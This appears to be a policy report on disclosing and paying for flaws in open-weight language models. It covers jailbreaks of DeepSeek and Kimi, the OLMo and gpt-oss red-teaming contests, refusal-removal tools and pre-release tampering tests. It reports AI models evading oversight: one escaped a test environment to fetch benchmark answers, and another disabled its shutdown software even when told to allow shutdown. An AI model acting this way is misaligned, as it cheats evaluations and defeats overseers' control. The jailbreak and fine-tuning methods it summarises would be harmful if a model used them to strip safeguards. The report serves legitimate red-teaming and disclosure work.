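FAR.AI's practice follows the logic of an embargo, but the same flaw can be patchable in one copy of a model and unpatchable in another. Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could add a filter that downloaded copies would lack. Under FAR.AI's practice, such a finding should go to both the developer and the wider community. The tester can do both by first telling DeepSeek and the main hosts, giving them a short time to respond, and then publishing.

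The case for publishing a flaw is that people can only protect themselves from problems they know about. A company that knows about the flaw can choose a different model for its email agent, or stop the agent from sending messages without approval. Flaws in open-weight models are also especially hard to keep secret, because anyone can test the same checkpoint for as long as they like without a provider noticing. The secret would have to last as long as people used their downloaded copies, whereas a software embargo usually has to last weeks or months.

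The case against publishing flaws is that a working jailbreak for an open-weight model, once shared, can enable widespread misuse indefinitely, as Struppek and colleagues warn. Publishing only a hint also carries some risk. CERT/CC advises "Don't tease", because knowing that a certain feature has a flaw can be enough for a skilled person to find it.

How much attackers gain from a published flaw depends on what they could already do. A published jailbreak is more useful against a hosted service that has not yet added a filter than against a private copy. Publishing does the most lasting damage when it reveals how to get dangerous help that even a model without refusals did not previously give. Everyone who has the weights could then use the method, and nobody could withdraw it.

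These differences favor publishing the warning but restricting the working details. The public warning can give the checkpoint, the type and seriousness of the harm, and any protective steps. Prompts that produce dangerous answers should go only to people who need them to build or test a defence. For flaws that harm users, it makes sense to publish more, because users need enough detail to check their own systems. CERT/CC's caution about hints still applies, but publishing nothing would leave companies building on the model with no reason to take precautions.

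### Who can act without a patch

A flaw report on an open-weight model can still be useful when the affected checkpoint will never change. Its contents should depend on who receives it.

| Recipient | What they can do | What they need from the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting services | Add a filter, watch for repeated attempts, or stop offering the model | Working examples, sent privately |
| Product builders | Choose another model, restrict an agent's tools, or require human approval | The affected checkpoint and a safe way to test their product |
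| Download sites | Put a warning on the model's page, or remove the model and harmful derivatives | The exact files and evidence of how serious the flaw is |
| Governments | Warn likely targets and strengthen defences against the kind of attack the model makes easier | What the model can do and how much skill a user needs |
| The developer | Protect its own service, and change the training data or safeguards of its next model | Full details, so that it can repeat the test |

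Product builders can often do more about agent hijacking than about the other kinds of flaw. A model that still follows planted instructions cannot send a user's passwords to an attacker if the product gives it no access to them. Governments matter most when the flaw is a dangerous capability, because they can help potential victims prepare even if nobody who holds the weights cooperates.

Testers have a reason to report a flaw privately even when the current checkpoint cannot be fixed, because the developer can add the finding to the tests it runs before releasing its next model, while it still controls every copy. The report helps only if the developer acts on it. In FAR.AI's test, a publicly posted jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

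## Bug bounties and prize contests for open-weight models

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope. A prize contest also pays for such reports, but it has a closing date and a fixed sum for the best entries. Software companies pay for reports because they can then fix the flaws. An open-weight developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so each report is worth less to it.

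### What the money buys

A company that pays a bounty gets the report and, usually, the tester's silence until a fix is ready. The payment also gives the tester a reason not to sell the flaw to someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a malicious finder may take a jailbreak to a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

A bug report keeps most of its value when the model is open-weight, because it can still lead to warnings, better filters and a safer next model.

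Paying researchers to keep a flaw secret is much less useful when the model can't be patched, and so is a long embargo. Temporary secrecy is still worth paying for if companies need time to protect hosted copies or other models with the same flaw.

Whether a developer needs to outbid the black market depends on what a buyer would gain. Someone with a private copy of the model has little reason to buy a jailbreak when they can download a derivative that never refuses. A reliable way to hijack other people's agents is probably worth much more to a criminal, because the victims are running the ordinary model and cannot anticipate the attack. After release, the case for a bounty is therefore strongest for flaws that harm users, because criminals would pay for them and users will act if warned.

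### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

In August 2024, the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference, invited hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately written documentation that promised more than the model could deliver, and they wanted the hackers to show where the model fell short of it. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

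Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, played the part of a company receiving the reports. They asked whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card, the document that describes a model's purpose and performance. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a guide from the event's hosts, summarized the payment rule as "Model documentation changes -> Bounty paid". Testers could earn money without anyone repairing OLMo, which suits open-weight models because a developer can correct a model card at any time.

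The judges changed the terms after half a day. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced a tenfold increase in the main bounty, to $500, for evidence strong enough to change the model card, and a new $50 bounty for a single prompt that made the model break a promise in the card. The judges reviewed the existing reports again under these terms and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because single examples were too easy to find.

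McGregor and colleagues think the $50 tier kept newcomers interested but also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks. One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the judges rejected his individual examples and again when they stopped paying for them. He then showed that whole classes of attack worked, and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total payout.

The winner of the prize for the best single report started with a jailbreak but dropped that approach. In an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner describes asking OLMo about laws that did not exist, which the model summarised as if they were real. The judges wanted 20 such prompts instead of the original eight. After receiving them, the judges added a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional.

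This flaw could harm the model's users, and lawyers using other models had already submitted invented cases to courts. McGregor and colleagues believe the warning makes similar harm much less likely among responsible users, but they don't measure its effect. Someone who downloaded OLMo earlier, or uses a product built on it, may never read the new card. The prize-winning discovery was also not entirely new, because the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation, which the participants did not have.

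Most of the reports were about getting past safeguards, and some of the weakness lay outside OLMo's weights. The organisers had paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate filter. Instead of blocking requests that WildGuard detected as harmful, the system sent them back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. The judges discovered this only while working through the reports. An operator could correct that setting without changing the weights, and a person running OLMo at home might not use WildGuard at all. The participants also worked mainly through a web page connected to a hosted copy and lacked tools for attacks that use the weights directly. The event therefore tested a small online service more than a downloaded model.

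Judging the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and they sent most back at the first stage, usually because the tester had given one example of a known kind of failure. Some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry to judge. They advise a company that can't judge reports about a particular use to forbid that use and train the model to refuse it. But anyone who holds a model's open weights can ignore the ban and undo the refusal training.

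AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains all the raw data from the event, and the organisers did not pay participants to keep their findings secret. McGregor and colleagues expected the jailbreak reports to help with the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's contest was much larger, with a prize fund of $500,000. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced it on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI published the weights, so no finding could affect the decision to release them. OpenAI also promised to publish a report and a set of test data, based on the confirmed findings, for other developers to use.

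Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) covered only gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. Each team could submit up to five previously unreported problems, and ten teams would receive $50,000 each. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI, Apollo Research and other organizations scored each problem on its severity, how many people it could affect, its novelty, how easily others could reproduce it, and how much the judges learned from the method. Teams could examine the weights but not retrain or alter them, which excluded the most straightforward way to misuse an open-weight model. OpenAI had tested that itself before release.

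The suggested topics also focused more on ways a model can fail its own user than on misuse. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) lists deception, hidden motives, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task.

OpenAI's red-teaming contest for gpt-oss-20b drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre whose team placed in the top 20. With ten prizes, fewer than 2% of entries could win. Because a contest like this pays for the best research, it gives someone with a dangerous finding little reason not to sell it. The contest also closed after three weeks, while people may use the model for years.

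Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won one of the ten prizes with University College London (Holistic AI, 2025). The team found flaws that appeared only when the model worked as an agent. One attack succeeded 67% of the time against the agent and never against the model alone. These figures come from the company's own press release promoting its product. If they hold up, companies that build agents can address the problem without waiting for new weights by limiting what each part of the agent can access.

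Another entry shows how an ordinary user could lose data without any attacker. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, asked gpt-oss-20b to delete a set percentage of files but spare the important ones. The model often put reaching the percentage ahead of sparing the important files. They tried three ways of naming the files, with ten runs of each. The model behaved riskily in all ten runs for two of them and in one run for the third. When they asked it to delete "most of" the files instead of giving a number, the problem disappeared. The test was small, with ten files at a time, but anyone with a copy of the model can act on the finding by not giving it numerical targets or by keeping it away from files they need to keep.

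At least one jailbreak from the contest also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account of the closing workshop by ndurner, an entrant. Keeping that finding private for a time would have been useful, because OpenAI could still protect o4-mini's users. The contest rules required teams to keep their findings private only until the submission deadline.

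There is no public sign that any finding led to corrected gpt-oss-20b weights. The promised report and test data don't appear to be public either, more than a year after the contest closed. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss, but they are for classifying content and OpenAI does not intend them for chat, so they don't replace the model in the contest. The contest's clearest benefit so far is the work that entrants published themselves.

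### What current programmes cover

While the gpt-oss contest was still open, OpenAI began taking applications for a bounty programme on GPT-5, a closed model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI vetted the testers and required them to keep everything confidential. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) says that the company was still strengthening GPT-5's safeguards and limits the scope to that model, so the same kind of jailbreak for gpt-oss would not qualify.

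The difference makes some sense, since OpenAI could use a confidential report to improve GPT-5's protection for everyone. But it also means that the company's paid, confidential channel for reporting dangerous biological findings did not cover the open-weight model, which it could not fix.

As of August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The main programmes differ widely in what they accept:

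| Developer | Jailbreak reports | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pays vetted testers for biological jailbreaks | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, weapons | Pays accepted testers for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covers even fixed jailbreaks unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic, hacking | Takes reports from anyone, without payment | No agreement to sign; testers coordinate the publication date |
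| Google DeepMind | Excludes them from its disclosure programme and relies on feedback buttons in its products | None stated |
| Meta | Excludes them | None stated |
| SpaceXAI | Excludes them from its bounty and gives an email address | None stated |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) keeps the $25,000 top prize and the confidentiality terms but reduces the number of questions to five.

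Such confidentiality would suit open-weight models poorly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements do not clearly let a tester report a jailbreak to a second company whose model has the same weakness. With an open-weight model, the second company may be a hosting service running the same checkpoint, and it may be the only one able to protect its customers. The terms also deter people. One Hacker News user wrote that the GPT-5.5 bounty was in their area of interest but that signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". Others post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

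No open-weight developer appears to offer a standing bounty for the behaviour of its published models. The OLMo exercise and the gpt-oss contest come closest, and both have ended. Longpre and colleagues found that the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI channels accept reports only about those companies' own systems, so a tester can't use them to report a flaw in another developer's model. Mozilla's 0DIN, CERT/CC and several incident databases take reports about any system, but like the developer, they can't patch or recall downloaded copies.

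### Bugs in the software that runs the model

Running an open-weight model requires software such as vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp, which loads the weights and produces answers. A fault in that software might let an attacker take over the computer. This is an ordinary security bug, and the software's maintainers can publish a patch without changing the weights. A bounty for it can pay for everything a software bounty normally covers, including the finder's silence for a limited time. Users still have to install the patch, but they can keep using the same model.

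A developer's bug bounty may cover only faults of this sort, or break-ins to its own servers, so anyone comparing developers should check whether it also covers the model's behaviour.

A software flaw sometimes comes from the model's weights. Lin and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b got stuck repeating itself on 81% of 200 test prompts when the software always chose the most likely next token. They warn that an attacker could use this to tie up a service. The tendency is in the model, but an operator can change the setting or cut off repetitive answers. A sensible bounty would therefore accept reports before anyone has determined whether the model or the software is at fault, then send them to whoever can act on them.

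### A bounty before the weights are published

Before release, the developer has the only copies and can still change or withhold the model. A bounty at that stage could therefore have all the benefits of a bounty on a closed model. Neither the OLMo exercise nor the gpt-oss contest was a pre-release bounty, but they give some idea of what one would require.

Testers would need access to a model that is not yet public. Giving the weights to thousands of contestants would come close to releasing them, so most would have to use a hosted copy, as the OLMo participants did. They could look for jailbreaks and flaws that harm users, but could not show what someone might get from the model by retraining it. Testing that would require the developer to let a smaller, vetted group retrain the model on machines the developer controlled.

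An outside organiser could run the contest. Gray Swan ran one for AI agents with UK AISI and ranked entrants by the number of different attacks that worked, then by speed. The top five each had 924 successes and won between about $3,700 and $9,300. Paying by the number of successful attacks spreads the money beyond a few winners, but the OLMo judges' trouble with $50 jailbreaks suggests that the organiser should also reward severity and good evidence.

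The developer would need to allow about eight weeks for a vetted contest based on OpenAI's timelines, plus time for any retraining and retesting. OpenAI gave gpt-oss contestants three weeks and planned just over two more for judging. For its GPT-5 bounty, it left three weeks between opening applications and starting the tests. Developers in a hurry to publish may find the delay hard to accept, though they could run some of the steps alongside their own tests.

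The promise to act matters most, and the developer would have to make it before seeing the results. It could commit to fixing serious flaws that harm users and to withholding the weights if testers showed a dangerous capability above a stated level. Promising to wait until no jailbreak worked would be unrealistic, because every model in Gray Swan's earlier public contest failed at least once. OpenAI set a partial precedent for reporting back when outside experts reviewed its pre-release tests of gpt-oss and it published which of their recommendations it had adopted. But METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities count as "High". Bounty hunters would need such criteria to know which findings could stop a release.

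Testers could keep a flaw confidential while the developer worked on a fix. If the developer published the weights with the flaw still there, testers should be free to warn users without sharing prompts that exploit it.

A developer would also have to set its rewards for flaws reported before and after release together. The gpt-oss contest gave no novelty points for a flaw that someone had already reported. If a developer announced a similar contest for launch day, a tester with early access could earn more by finding a flaw beforehand and not reporting it until the weights were out.

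## Jailbreaks found by the public after release

People keep looking for jailbreaks in an open-weight model long after any contest has closed, and some post what they find publicly. Attackers can use a posted jailbreak immediately, researchers can study it, and companies can train filters on it. The developer can also make sure its next model resists it, but there is much less evidence that this happens.

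### Why people with the weights rarely need a jailbreak

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes a May 2026 Financial Times investigation of software that removes a model's tendency to refuse. Using a tool available on GitHub, the Financial Times altered Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

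The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

These are Weidmann's own figures. Download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users is probably much lower. The figures also don't show what those users did with the models. The claim about speed is easier to believe, because the newspaper altered Llama 3.3 even faster. Ninety minutes was too short for anyone to find a jailbreak in Gemma 4, report it and wait for a fix.

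Altered models are so easy to make or download that a new jailbreak adds very little for anyone running a private copy. Finding one after release is therefore less useful to both attackers and defenders, and matters mostly for copies that companies run for customers.

Jailbreaks of hosted copies may matter most for the largest models, because few people can run those at home. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology report, gives the size of the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even the compressed version is far too large for a single consumer machine. Someone who wants to misuse such a model has to either rent servers or use a hosting service, and a jailbreak is useful in the second case.

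Alice had not told Google, Meta or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the Financial Times, but the companies' replies to the newspaper suggest that private notice would have changed little. Google called the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its own models rigorously before launch. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. Meta declined to comment.

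### A known jailbreak that worked on the next DeepSeek model

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 shows how effective an already public jailbreak can be. Struppek and colleagues first made harmful requests directly, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused them all. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area.

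The most successful of the three attacks was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time without changes, and the testers estimate that it takes about 15 minutes to use. The other two attacks, which the testers developed themselves, each succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

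Struppek and colleagues present the result as a danger of open weights, but they sent every request through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter. If it had one, the filter stopped almost nothing. The jailbreak therefore worked partly because DeepSeek had not blocked it on its own servers, even though it was already public.

DeepSeek had also missed an earlier chance to test for the jailbreak, which was public while V3.2 was the current model. Trying it on V4-Pro before publishing the weights would have taken little effort. It isn't known whether anyone at DeepSeek had seen the jailbreak, or whether the company tried to train V4-Pro to resist it and failed. Struppek and colleagues conclude only that any changes to the model's safeguards had not dealt with it.

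Closed models can also be easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, which differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. All four companies control every copy of their models, so that control can't explain the gap. A likely explanation is the effort each company puts into its safeguards.

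DeepSeek has since paid Concordia AI to test a later version of V4 Pro. The results appeared in November in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed the tests and interpreted the results, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. Those are good terms for an independent test, but the arrangement alone doesn't show that DeepSeek has fixed what earlier testers found.

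### Moonshot's three months of warning

Mindgard warned Moonshot about a Kimi jailbreak in July 2026, about three months before Moonshot released its next model. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's reporting, gives the dates. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. On 12 September, it published a blog post that left out essential details of its method. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

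The jailbreak worked on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models discussed both subjects and produced further ideas unprompted, but that Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work in practice. Moonshot said it welcomed outside testing and was reviewing the matter internally. It also told Mindgard that in its own tests the model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests.

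Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in late October and published the weights on 5 November. Four days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported results much like those for DeepSeek. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when FAR.AI used a jailbreak. The jailbreak worked in every area the team tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

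Moonshot may not have ignored Mindgard's report. It may have blocked Mindgard's jailbreak and missed a different one, and it had little time to retrain the model if it began only after the BBC got in touch. But the model's high refusal rate for direct requests was no evidence that it would withstand an attack. People could already download the weights when FAR.AI published its results, so Moonshot could use the finding only to protect its own service and improve later models.

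Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the data and exercises used to train K3.1 Pro, a change that is harder for a user to undo than refusal training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

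Removing material from K3.1 Pro's training data therefore made the model somewhat worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but it is still much better at hacking than K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. The cuts applied only to the new training, so they probably did little to remove what K3 had already learned. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

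It is also unclear whether outside testers influenced the decision. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a reason for caution about any powerful model, whether or not outsiders have tested it. Constantin notes that K3 had attracted criticism in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The criticism may have influenced Moonshot, but the company has not been reported as saying so.

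Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, doubts that removing dangerous material is always enough. He told the Financial Times that it could leave a model "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. This is a reasonable worry about a hosted model, which has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them. It matters less for a private copy whose owner has removed the refusals, because that copy would answer anyway and its lack of dangerous knowledge is the only protection left.

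### Whether outside reports strengthened GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seems to be the most promising example of an open-weight model that improved because of public findings. CAISI found that it may be more robust against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse for hacking with 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of the requests in either case, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail with the jailbreak than without it.

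GLM-5.2 did less well on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. Here too, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were accurate.

CAISI tested only the published weights, with their refusal training intact, so the results are reassuring mainly for companies that run GLM-5.2 and want it to refuse harmful requests.

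CAISI does not explain why GLM-5.2 did better, and Z.ai published no results of its own for safeguards or agent security. Z.ai may have trained the model on jailbreaks that people had posted, or it may have improved its refusal training in general without using anyone's report.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. It also appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models when an automated search designed attacks specifically for it. This suggests a broader improvement, because training only against known attacks should have left the model no better than its rivals against new ones. The evidence is weak, because the search covered one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, with five runs. The results also may not apply to jailbreaks, since a model can get better at resisting planted instructions without getting better at refusing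 its own user.

There is no established link between outside jailbreak reports and GLM-5.2's robustness. Z.ai later delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, over cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was about the model's hacking ability, so it doesn't show that Z.ai had learned from jailbreak reports.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is another possible example. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports on 34 tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But it still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned only that shutdown was coming, and in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.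 Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. These results mainly concern an agent's behaviour during a task, and they don't show whether the jailbreak from V3.2 still works or why the model improved.

The clearer examples of outside testing leading to fixes come from closed models. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that OpenAI and Google made fixes after FAR.AI tested GPT-5 and disclosed a benchmark of models' attempts at persuasion, and that these improved the latest versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post also announces new funding, so FAR.AI has a reason to emphasise its successes, but it does name the work, the companies and the models that changed. No comparable public account seems to exist of a jailbreak report leading to changes in a later open-weight model.

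Open-weight developers could publish which known jailbreaks they tried on a new model and how often each one worked. Testers would still need to try new attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist the jailbreaks on a published list without making it much safer.

### What public testing is still good for

A company choosing a model can use public testing to check the developer's claims, even if the developer never responds to the results. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. CAISI found that the model performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whose tasks Z.ai could not have included in training. Companies can use FAR.AI's Kimi results to check refusal rates in the same way. A company that had seen only Moonshot's figures for direct requests might have decided it didn't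 need a filter.

Open weights make such checks more precise. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself, so it knew that no filter was affecting the answers. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API or other hosting companies might give different results. Another tester can repeat the work on the same weights years later.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active, and tested the official weights on another company's servers without that filter. This comparison would be impossible with most closed models. In principle, it can show how much of a model's safety comes from the weights and how much from the filter. But Agarwal had the model's reasoning switched on in the first setup and off in the second, so any difference in the results may not be due to the filter. Anyone with access to a host that runs the weights could repeat the comparison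 with the same reasoning setting in both.

Outsiders need a model's weights to measure how easily someone could remove its refusals, or whether data filtering survives hostile retraining. Sending questions to an API isn't enough. The Financial Times was able to show how quickly Llama 3.3's safeguards could be removed only because Meta had published the weights, though the same access also lets people misuse a model.

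Much public testing doesn't need access to the weights, though. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, based on interviews with the group's leaders, correctly argues that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones. But Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API, as FAR.AI had done with V4-Pro. Both could have run the same tests on a closed model, so neither study shows what open weights add.

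Companies can also use public jailbreaks to train filters, since the method Peng and colleagues tested needs only a few successful examples. A hosting service could take these from posted jailbreaks, but it is less clear how many do. DeepSeek had access to the public jailbreak and controlled its own service, but FAR.AI's attack still worked every time.

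## Outside testing with full access before release

Before release, a developer can still retrain the model, delay publishing it or decide not to publish it. People who download the weights will also be able to retrain the model, so testers need to learn how it could behave after others modify it, as well as how it behaves when released.

### What a refusal test leaves out

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the risk of misuse by sending the models harmful requests and counting refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. OpenAI conducted the study on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025.

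OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test that requires long written answers about the five stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, it scored above 20%, the company's rough estimate of how human experts would score. The extra biology training was probably not essential, since every version without refusals seemed able to put together relevant information on all five stages. Someone who saw only the released model's score could easily have concluded that it lacked dangerous knowledge.

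Refusal tests are still useful to a company that will run the model unaltered for its customers, but for private copies it is more useful to test what a capable adversary could get from the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract through further training, even if the likely misusers are amateurs who would download someone else's altered version. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger. Refusal counts are therefore likely to become more misleading over time.

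### What testers receive and measure

In a full-access audit, the developer gives testers the model's weights and lets them examine its internal calculations as it runs. In a tampering test, they also modify the weights and measure what the modified model can do. Researchers have mostly studied modification through further training, but Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, such as compressing it or merging it with another model.

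Testers first have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. A student with one graphics card and a company with a million-dollar budget would get different results from the same weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave this assumption vague. He proposes that they specify six things in advance: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether two tests of a model reached different results only because the testers assumed different attackers.

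The testers then measure the altered model's dangerous skills. Comparing its scores with the original model's shows how much the tampering added, and comparing them with human experts' scores gives a rough idea of whether the model is skilled enough to matter. Comparing them with other open-weight models' scores shows what researchers call the release's marginal risk, which is how much it would add to what people can already download.

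Even with full access, testers can only estimate a model's worst behaviour, because one team's failure to bring out a skill doesn't prove that nobody else could. Tse and colleagues say tampering tests give a tighter upper bound on that behaviour than ordinary tests do, but "upper bound" is too strong a term for an estimate. Casper and colleagues note that testing every attack would take too much computing power and that results depend heavily on the settings and training data the testers choose. A safeguard can withstand some attacks and fail against others. Most tests also measure a stand-in for the real danger, such as answering questions about laboratory work, which is easier than doing it. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

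### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of hostile fine-tuning before release. For that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned a nearly finished checkpoint using OpenAI's own training system.

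They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third severe risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

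The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered model was no more capable than o3, OpenAI could infer that it was also below "High". For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

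| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Biology: errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Biology: long answers on weapon-making | Lower | No clear difference |
| Biology: errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
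| Biology: average of four tests by SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking: professional-level puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Hacking: simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

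The hacking version was hardly better than the original. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be feasible for someone searching open-source code on their own computer, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

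The hacking result was an estimate for attackers in August 2025 and is probably out of date. Wallace and colleagues used simple agent software and cited research in which more elaborate software improved results. Attackers can now run the same gpt-oss weights with better software, which may overcome some of the weaknesses that limited the model in OpenAI's tests.

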